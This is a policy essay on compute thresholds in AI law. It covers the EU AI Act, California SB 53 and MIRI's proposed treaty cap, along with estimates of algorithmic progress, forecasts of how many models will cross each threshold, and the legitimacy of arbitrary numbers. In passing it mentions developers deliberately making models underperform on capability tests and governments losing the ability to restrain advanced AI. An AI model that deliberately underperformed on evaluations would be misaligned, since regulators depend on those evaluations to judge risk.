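A shared list of models above 10^25 FLOP helps regulators only while it contains the models worth watching. That depends on how closely training compute tracks what a model can do, and this relationship changes every year even if nobody amends the law.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) first set out the full case for using compute as a proxy for risk in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data, that models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to be more dangerous because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them more heavily.

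Each of the three links between compute and danger is imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and abilities sometimes appear suddenly even though the error falls smoothly. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with an attack. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute to danger, the correlation between compute and danger would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

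Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on practical grounds. Regulators can test a model's abilities only once training is under way, and a developer could make the model do badly on purpose. Nobody knows the number of users before release. Compute largely avoids these problems, and companies that rent out the chips can confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler also estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold spares most small developers.

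They would still use compute only as a first filter, and use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to do some testing, but a dangerous model below it may go unnoticed.

### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker set out her doubts about compute thresholds at length in July 2024. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from her company, Cohere, summarises her argument that better data, new model designs and improvements after training can all make a model more capable without more training compute, and that the danger depends partly on where people deploy it. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the threshold for low birth weight, where good evidence links the measure to harm. Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" in a passage that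 Ansari quotes.

Some of the primer's evidence is weaker than it looks. It lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. But training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the Commission's formula, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the 3.7 × 10^23 needed to train 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The primer also compares newer models with older ones, which shows that methods improve, but compute could still be a good guide to which of this year's models are the most capable.

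The policy writer Dean Ball objected on different grounds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks according to their capital, and banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is an expense, so AI companies try to use less of it for the same result whether or not a law sets a threshold for it. Ball thinks this leaves legislators with two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the largest models grow, smaller companies will soon reach the same abilities below it. If they keep it fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

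Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, so a government could set the threshold just above the compute used for the last generation, test any model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing. This is a sensible way to notice a danger when it first appears, but it doesn't deal with smaller models that later acquire the same ability. The article also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long term.

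### Compute spent after pre-training

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-wrote, gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question, have become more important to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. The European and Californian laws count later training too, so they avoid part of this problem.

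Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold counts inference. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 when the model can make many attempts or reason at length. This hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement, but even a tenfold difference would equal the whole gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

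*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes estimating a model's abilities from a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would score the same if it used ten times as much inference compute. But users can decide how long a model works on their questions, and can change this after release, so a regulator who adopted this measure would have a better proxy but could not apply it before training. Arnold and Bernardo think training compute is still informative, because at any given level of inference compute, the model with more training compute tends to do better.

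### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

A first filter can be rough, but a treaty cap forbids everything above it. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team chose its cap of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed treaty caps. The team wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can build it safely, but otherwise wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can. The team says "nobody knows" how much compute would be too much.

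Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's error, can't show how much compute is dangerous, because nobody can say which error rate corresponds to a dangerous ability and the relationships hold only while methods and data stay the same. The team therefore argues that governments should be cautious and stop well below the largest existing models, just as a driver in fog should brake if they know there is a cliff somewhere ahead. The team thought those models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. It also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable.

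The team also considered how low the numbers could go. It set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. It gave little weight to ease of detection, which would have favoured a higher cap.

A simple model shows the limits of justifying a cap by uncertainty about where the danger begins. Suppose the dangerous amount of compute is equally likely to lie in any of the six tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^30. Raising the cap by one step brings a benefit of V and adds a one-in-six chance of a catastrophe that costs L. Raising it is worthwhile if V is greater than L/6, and the result is the same at every step. If the catastrophe is bad enough that L/6 exceeds V, the cap belongs at the bottom of the range. Caution alone therefore can't determine where to set the cap, because the answer depends on where the range begins, which nobody knows.

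The team doesn't calculate a starting point, but we can reconstruct one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite an estimate that two public models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. Suppose that 10^26 was safe with the methods of that time and that the treaty takes two years to arrive. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same abilities to a third each year, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough by then. The figure would be 2.8 × 10^24 if they cut it to a sixth each year, and 10^24 if they cut it to a tenth.

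On these assumptions, the cap should be between 10^24 and 10^25, and MIRI's number is at the cautious end. The assumptions rule out 10^26, but they don't establish an exact number within the range. The team calls its thresholds a "current best guess" and says it isn't tied to them. Someone who thinks danger begins far above existing models would reject the whole range, and the need for a common number wouldn't answer her objection.

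### How fast the compute needed falls

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln r years. That is 2.1 years when r is 3 and 1.3 years when r is 6. A model at the European threshold can then do what a model at the Californian threshold, which is ten times higher, could do at the start.

Researchers disagree widely about r. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that Anson Ho and others estimated it at 2.83 in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. Ho has since produced a higher estimate with other colleagues. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability is

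C = k ln F + b,

where F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods.

Models of the same generation share the same methods, so k, the capability gained per unit of ln F, can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation, where F is compute. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b, the part of capability that doesn't depend on compute, rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reduce ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year without losing any capability, which means using about a sixth of the previous year's compute.

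The result depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA generations give yearly factors of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues trust the third result less, though they couldn't explain the difference and had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

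| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others in 2024, as reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.83 | 2.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years (from 7 months to never) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 (range 3 to 40) | 1 year (7 months to 2.1 years) |
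| *The Closing Window* | 3 to 60 | 7 months to 2.1 years |

The factor may also differ between large and small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, a new design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both helped more at larger scales, so part of what looks like steady progress in methods may have come from growing budgets. If so, methods have improved less for small developers than the averages suggest, and a treaty that froze budgets would also slow the drift.

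Even at the lower estimates, a compute threshold shared by several governments will cover models of different ability if it applies at different times. President Biden's order used 10^26 operations in October 2023, and New York's law will apply the same number from January 2027. If training efficiency triples each year, a new model at the threshold in 2027 will be as capable as one that would have taken more than 30 times as much compute in 2023. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the ratio is nearly 300.

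Heim and Koessler warn against simply lowering the number to compensate for better training methods. If society gets better at defending itself, a given ability becomes less dangerous, so better methods set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. *The Closing Window* points to a harder constraint, since developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on computers too small to monitor. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at half their peak speed, 16 of these chips perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would come within their reach in about five and a half years if the compute required falls threefold each year, and in just over three years if it falls sixfold.

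### More models above the line

Better methods make models below the line more capable, and growing budgets push more models over it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Compute is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a line that only rich companies could reach in 2024 will come within reach of others.

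Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will cross each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, and the range that contained 90% of the results for 2028.

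| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9 to 56) |

The same method reproduced the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges. The medians are probably too low because the underlying database includes only notable models, though the count also includes some models available only in countries where the laws don't apply. On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 will cover about as many models at the end of 2028 as 10^25 does at the end of 2026, so raising the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of growth in the number of covered models.

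### Why a shared number is hard to revise

A fixed compute threshold serves its purpose less well over time, even as companies and officials get used to it. Driving on the left, by contrast, is as safe fifty years after the rule is adopted as on the first day.

Legislators who want to correct for the changing meaning of a compute threshold first have to decide what they were trying to hold constant. Suppose they set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the training compute of the largest models at the time. The training compute of the largest models then grows fivefold a year.

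| What the line should keep track of | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the largest models | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| The same abilities, if the yearly factor is 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The same abilities, if the yearly factor is 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

After two years, the two aims require thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 225. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 serves neither aim, though it might look like a compromise.

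Developers and other governments prefer a threshold that doesn't change. A company plans its training runs around the number, and a government that copied it has to decide whether to follow each revision. To weigh this stability against accuracy, suppose that an outdated threshold does harm at a yearly rate equal to the square of its error, measured in factors of ten, and that each revision does 1 unit of harm. If the right number drifts by g factors of ten a year, resetting the threshold to the right number every T years does an average of 1/T + g²T²/3 units of harm a year. This is lowest when T³ = 3/(2g²).

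If the threshold is meant to track abilities and the yearly factor is 3, g is 0.48 and the best interval between revisions is 1.9 years. If the factor is 6, the best interval is 1.4 years. For a rule about which side of the road to drive on, g is zero, so there is never a reason to revise it. If many governments share the compute threshold and having to change it together makes each revision eight times as burdensome, the best interval only doubles, to 3.8 years for a factor of 3. Coordination value is therefore a reason to revise a threshold less often, but it can't justify keeping the same number indefinitely.

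Governments can also reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance on when and how the number will change. If several governments moved from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 on an announced date, as Swedish drivers switched sides of the road on a single morning, they would share a threshold before and after the change.

### Who revises the number, and within what limits

The reviews scheduled in California and New York are only advisory, so the number stays the same unless the legislature changes it. The EU can change its number faster by delegated amendment because this doesn't need Parliament's full approval, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that a faster process doesn't settle how an expert panel would choose the new number.

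The AI Act gives the Commission little guidance on whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, as a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. But if the threshold is meant to capture a fixed level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford a given amount of compute, but doesn't change what that compute can do. The Commission could therefore defend a change in either direction.

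Arnold and Bernardo think updating may be the most important part of an AI law, and note that the final version of SB 1047 allowed adjustments only for inflation. They accept that people have reasons to fear updates, since companies may face sudden changes and an agency may extend the law to systems the legislature never had in mind or lack the expertise to choose well. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals, public consultation, a competent and well-funded agency, and a clause stating the law's purpose. Their sample clause would limit updates to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase a particular risk. That would stop an agency from regulating ordinary chatbots, but because either condition is enough, the agency would have no guidance on which aim to follow when they conflict.

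A law could in principle adjust for better methods automatically, much as SB 1047 adjusted for inflation, by counting effective compute, the amount of compute a model would have needed with an earlier year's methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure effective compute, developers can't know it before training, and publishing it could reveal how far a company's methods have advanced.

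### Thresholds tied to the largest models

A law could also define its threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute, and that resets every three months. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. Governments that adopted the same rule would also share a number without renegotiating it, provided they agreed on which model was the largest.

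The disadvantage is that a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals do. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a company is planning a model with 10^26. If a rival then trains one with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 at the next reset and the company's model is no longer covered, though it is no safer than before. The three-month periods give developers some notice, but a large training run can take longer than that. A company that kept its largest model secret would also leave the threshold too low for everyone else.

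Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by test results instead of compute. Their definition includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They point out that if progress slowed, very few systems would be in scope, because last year's best score would be close to this year's. They note that a specialised model could be dangerous in one field but do badly on general tests.

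Relative thresholds suit a regulator who wants to examine whatever is new. They work poorly for a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability. Once the largest models have passed that level, the threshold keeps rising, and more and more developers build models that reach the dangerous level but fall below the threshold. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between relative and fixed thresholds depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its size relative to the largest models.

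### Proposed revisions by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the European, Californian and New York laws still used the numbers their legislators had first chosen. Biden's order had told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

The recommended increase in the EU threshold to 10^26 would keep the law focused on the most advanced models. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, says, however, that governments must lower a training threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

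If the EU adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that the number of models above its threshold would fall from 77 to 24. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a new model just above the old threshold of 10^25 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods. That is more than 13 times the compute of GPT-4, one of the models the EU set its original threshold to catch. Even with the same threshold as California, the Commission would still have to explain why it no longer presumed that the new model posed a systemic risk.

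## What legitimacy requires of a number that could have been different

Clara runs a company that has just trained a harmless model with, by its own estimate, 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. She accepts that the EU had to put its threshold somewhere, but she wants to know why she should take on expensive duties when lawmakers could as easily have chosen 1.2 × 10^25 and exempted her. Anna, who must by law drive on the right, could ask a similar question, since lawmakers could as easily have chosen the left. Philosophers have several accounts of why people should defer to an authority that picks among acceptable options, and most of them justify Anna's deference better than Clara's.

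### Authority as a way to coordinate

Finnis thinks a community usually has to settle open questions by authority. He also thinks a body normally has that authority if people will generally go along with what it decides, though this presumption can fail. So Anna should follow the legislature, because only the legislature can get every driver onto the same side of the road.

The EU can likewise get developers to follow one set of rules for dangerous models, but Clara complains that her model isn't dangerous. In a 1984 essay, Finnis argued that people can't choose which of a legal system's rules to follow, since everyone benefits when others obey rules they would rather ignore. Clara relies on contracts and patents, so she has some reason to put up with a rule that fits her badly. But she would have the same reason to put up with a threshold of 10^23, so it does little to justify the actual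 threshold.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks of authority as a service. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that a body normally has authority over a person if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directions than by judging for herself. He adds that the directions should be based on those reasons, and that she should let them replace her own weighing of those reasons. For example, a driver already has a reason to avoid collisions, and she will avoid more of them by following the highway code than by guessing which side other drivers will take.

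Clara already has a reason not to release a dangerous model, so on Raz's view she should defer to the law if following it is a more reliable way to avoid that danger than trusting her own judgment. Suppose 100 developers just above the threshold are all sure that their models are harmless, but ten of them are wrong. Testing costs €5 million per model and prevents an average of €100 million of harm when the model is dangerous. If the developers all trust themselves, nobody tests and the public loses €1 billion, whereas following the law would cost them €500 million in total. A developer who can't tell whether it is one of the ten should therefore defer.

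But Clara may be able to tell. If her evidence lowers the chance of danger to 1%, testing costs her €5 million and prevents an expected loss of only €1 million. Raz accepts that authority can vary between people in this way. He says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if everyone else is.

Raz also distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. Someone who adds up a long column of whole numbers can be wildly wrong without noticing, but if the answer comes out as a fraction, anyone can see the mistake without redoing the sum. He leaves open whether people have to follow directions that are clearly mistaken. If they don't, Clara might be free to ignore the threshold if her model did so badly on every test that nobody could think it dangerous. But she has €5 million at stake, so she isn't the best person to decide how clear the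 mistake is.

### Why a convention doesn't need a ruler

Leslie Green, another legal philosopher, argues in *The Authority of the State* (1988) that solving coordination problems doesn't give anybody a right to rule. People who want to match one another need an option that stands out, and many things can make one stand out. If a popular newspaper in a new country told drivers to keep right, and everyone expected everyone else to do it, Anna would have the same reason to keep right as if parliament had passed a law, which is to match the other drivers. But nobody would say she had a duty to obey the newspaper.

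10^25 already stands out as a threshold, but that makes no difference to Clara. She knows that other developers test models that cross it, but she gains nothing by testing a harmless model herself. So coordination makes authority unnecessary for Anna and gives Clara hardly any reason to comply.

A defender of the coordination account can reply that people often notice an option because an authority chose it. Swedish drivers would hardly have switched to the right in 1967 if only a newspaper had told them to, especially when most voters had wanted to stay on the left. This is true, and it explains why governments are so useful for changing conventions. But it shows only why people expect one another to follow the government, and Clara needs a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what other developers do.

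### Settling a disagreement

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that people who lose a majority vote have a reason to respect the resulting law, even though they can go on arguing that it is wrong. He describes people who disagree about what they should do together, but who would each rather act together on a view they think mistaken than not act together at all. He calls this situation the circumstances of politics. A majority vote lets them act while giving each person's view equal weight, and it doesn't require anyone to pretend that the disagreement has gone away.

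Anna hardly needs this argument, because she doesn't mind which side she drives on. Clara probably has opinions about how much risk Europe should accept from AI, and so do people who would set the threshold at 10^24, but they can't all have the law they want. If Clara is a European citizen, she helped elect some of the people who settled the question, and her vote counted as much as anyone else's.

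If Clara's company is in Seoul, she had no vote, but the AI Act covers her model once she offers it in Europe. The argument also supports the legislature's choice of 10^25 more strongly than it would support a new number chosen by the Commission, whose officials are unelected. A fair vote on how cautious to be doesn't show that Clara's model needs testing. She can respect the outcome and still think the law should have had a better way to handle cases like hers.

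Allen Buchanan thinks people face a coordination problem when they decide which institutions to support. In *Institutional Legitimacy* (2018), he argues that courts and regulators work well only if many people cooperate with them voluntarily. If everyone cooperated only with institutions that met their own ideal of justice, few institutions would function. People therefore need a shared standard less demanding than full justice, and he thinks they use the idea of legitimacy to supply it.

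Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for global institutions in 2006. Under it, an institution should avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people couldn't get from a feasible alternative, and act in line with its own stated aims. It should also give outsiders enough information to challenge it.

This seems the most promising account for Clara. She wants somebody to regulate AI, since an accident with a rival's model could ruin her business too. If developers refused to cooperate whenever they disliked a threshold, no regulator could regulate them. So she has a reason to accept 10^25 as part of supporting a decent institution, even if she would have chosen another number.

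Her support is conditional, though. If regulators say 10^25 picks out the most advanced models but keep using it long after those models have become much larger, they are no longer pursuing their stated aim. The ministry that tells Anna to keep right can't fail in this way, because keeping right will prevent collisions just as well in fifty years. Companies might also all support a weak regulator because it suits them. Buchanan would reply that they need moral reasons to support it, but then its legitimacy comes mostly from those reasons and much less from coordination.

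### What Clara is owed

Anna benefits every time she obeys the rule, and she would obey it without a penalty. Clara pays €5 million for tests that will find nothing, and she would be no worse off if her rivals used a different threshold. She also risks more by refusing than she did a year ago, because the Commission can now investigate providers and order them to correct breaches. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

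Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the campaigners Soares interviewed, wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If the Commission takes that advice, it may never contact Clara. But she would still have the duties and would be relying on officials not to enforce them.

So Clara is owed more justification than "everyone has to follow the same number". She should be able to learn why the threshold falls in this range, and there should be some limit on the burden she bears because of the law's mistake about her model. It would be odd for Anna to ask for either.

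### What experts disagreed about

The evidence suggests that developers and others are not all indifferent between thresholds. If they were, Clara's complaint would be unusual and lawmakers could largely ignore it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 experts, which researchers from Oxford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD's AI policy network conducted in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

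| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
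| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts saw some value in countries sharing thresholds, but they rated the statement that thresholds should be justified slightly higher. They didn't agree on how to justify them. No statement divided them more than the one about whether some thresholds should use training compute.

Respondents from companies also gave a lower average rating than everyone else to using compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79). Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the company group may have been small, since all five of its averages in the comparison could have come from only 12 people.

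Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive. They invited 379 people, fewer than half of whom took part, and nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. The survey didn't ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have encouraged people to assume they were. It is also two years old. When it ran, the EU's duties for general-purpose models hadn't yet begun, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 during the survey.

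### Counting revenue instead of compute

Some companies would rather change what a threshold measures than its value. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) that lawmakers who want to spare small companies should base thresholds on revenue.

Appenzeller and Perault point out that startups need good models to compete with large companies, so both may train models of similar size. They also think that compute thresholds go out of date too quickly for regulators to keep up. Their example is a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, which would now cover almost every serious developer. That threshold is based on parameters rather than compute, but it went out of date in the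 same way.

Appenzeller and Perault are equally critical of thresholds based on training costs, because developers increasingly build on one another's work. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the model cost close to $1 billion. A regulator could defend either figure. Revenue is easier to assign to a company, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

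The firm has an obvious interest in this argument. A startup may raise and spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it earns much, so a revenue threshold would exempt it when a compute threshold might not. The argument is still a good one for deciding who can afford to comply. It is much weaker for deciding which models are dangerous, because having few customers doesn't make a developer's model safer.

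Timing also favours compute thresholds over revenue thresholds. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, but it usually earns revenue from a model only after releasing it, when the time for testing has passed. Under a revenue threshold, a company that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing could train one of the largest models in the world without any duties. One respondent to the public consultation accompanying the expert survey thought that compute thresholds already protect smaller companies, because using that much compute is expensive. On that view, a startup that can spend $100 million on a training run isn't small.

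The table shows how three imaginary companies would fare.

| Company | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded startup | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Established software company | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | 10^22 FLOP | $20 billion | No | No | Yes |

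The startup would want lawmakers to count revenue, the supermarket would want them to count compute, and the software company would be happy only with 10^26. None is indifferent the way Anna is. SB 53 uses both tests for its heavier duties, which wouldn't apply to any of the three. The startup would still have to produce a transparency report if it deployed its model in California.

Counting revenue instead of compute wouldn't make the number less arbitrary. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a cut-off of $5 million, which they consider too low, and a Texas one with a cut-off of $100 billion, which they think would probably separate startups from larger companies. The second is 20,000 times the first, while the compute thresholds in Europe and California differ by a factor of ten.

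### Being open about what is conventional

If officials chose 10^25 partly because it is round, they should say so. They can do this without implying that the whole rule is arbitrary. The EU could tell Clara that training compute is a rough guide to capability, and that it chose a range to cover the strongest models of the time and picked a round number within it. She would then know which part of the decision to dispute.

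It would help if researchers agreed on what the evidence shows. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no consensus on compute thresholds. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise a search for common ground modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

IPCC scientists try to reach agreement by discussion rather than voting. When they fail, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and publish dissenting comments. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents their findings. A similar body for AI could tell lawmakers which range the evidence supports and leave the exact number to them. People would then not have to wonder, as they did with the 2°C target, whether the number was a scientific result or a political choice.

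Admitting that 10^25 is partly conventional could make it harder to defend, though. A lobbyist who hears this will ask for 2 × 10^25, and then for 4 × 10^25. Officials can answer that the range of reasonable thresholds isn't conventional, but they may not know exactly where it ends. In practice, a round number gives them somewhere to stop, as 50% does for a negotiator making concessions.

Bommasani acknowledges that scientific consensus also has a drawback. Critics of the IPCC say its search for agreement favours outcomes that scientists can estimate and plays down extreme possibilities, which AI experts disagree about most. An agreed range could therefore leave out the dangers that led lawmakers to want a threshold, and officials who relied on it would have to disclose that possibility.

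Even so, openness seems worth the risk. Anna's reason to keep right doesn't weaken when she learns that keeping left would have worked. If Clara would stop complying once she learned how officials chose the number, she was complying because of a false belief, which a critic will eventually correct.

### A say for the people who bear the burden

The experts in the Oxford survey strongly opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) more than from companies (1.12) or the people most affected by the risks (1.04), and least from the general public (0.66).

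The EU has consulted widely on the details of its rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened a consultation on which models and companies the rules cover (AI Office, 2025). The European Commission published the resulting *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. According to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply.

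But the negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, and neither exercise could change its threshold of 10^25 operations, which determines who has the duties and was already law. People could comment only on how to count operations and how to carry out the duties.

Outsiders had more influence earlier. Uuk writes that the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group he speaks for, warned in August 2021 that the draft Act didn't deal with general-purpose models. The final version covers them. He is describing his own group's success, but he also says ChatGPT made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

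A consultation can easily favour whoever has the most staff to send. The experts gave their second-highest rating in the survey (1.54) to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Clara's small company might find that a much larger rival had already argued for a threshold just above the rival's own next model. Some companies that will cross the threshold in 2028 don't exist yet, so nobody can consult them.

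Some participants also worried that ordinary people know too little about AI to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, but it isn't a reason to ignore their views on how much risk to accept in return for better AI, which expertise can't settle. Lawmakers who consult only developers will hear a lot about the €5 million but very little from the people an untested model might harm.

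### A way to rebut the classification

Under the AI Act, Clara must notify the European Commission that her model has crossed the threshold. The Commission's *Article 52* lets her argue in that notification that the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject her arguments if she can't substantiate them.

Systemic risks come from high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Commission's guidelines, Clara would therefore need evidence, such as test results, that her model is well behind the leaders. She bears the burden of proof, and her arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. If the Commission plans to reject them, it will send her a draft decision, let her reply and give its reasons. Her duties continue while she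 waits for a decision.

A developer can escape the classification if her model is too weak to do harm, but not by arguing that good safeguards make it safe. This makes sense, because the duties that come with the classification are how regulators find out whether a developer's safeguards work.

Since the notification may be due before training begins, Clara may also have to make her case with only a forecast of the model's capabilities. If the Commission accepts her forecast and the facts later change substantially, she has to notify the Commission again.

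SB 53 has no comparable procedure, so a model above its threshold is a frontier model however weak or harmless it may be.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of crossing the threshold | Commission presumes high-impact capabilities | Model is a frontier model |
| Chance to show that the model is an exception | Yes, with the notification | None |
| Duties while the developer argues | Continue | No procedure to wait for |
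| Later reassessment of one model | On request after six months, if the Commission designated the model individually | None |

If the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Oddly, Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model crossed the threshold. Yet Clara's case is likely to get stronger with time. The guidelines say that the level of high-impact capabilities will rise as models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may be far behind by 2027.

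The word "exceptionally" also looks increasingly out of place. It made sense when nearly every model above 10^25 was among the most advanced, but Kumar and Manning's forecast puts 77 models above the threshold by the end of 2026, and they can't all be among the most advanced. If most developers just above the threshold could truthfully make Clara's argument, the Commission would be using exceptions as a substitute for raising it.

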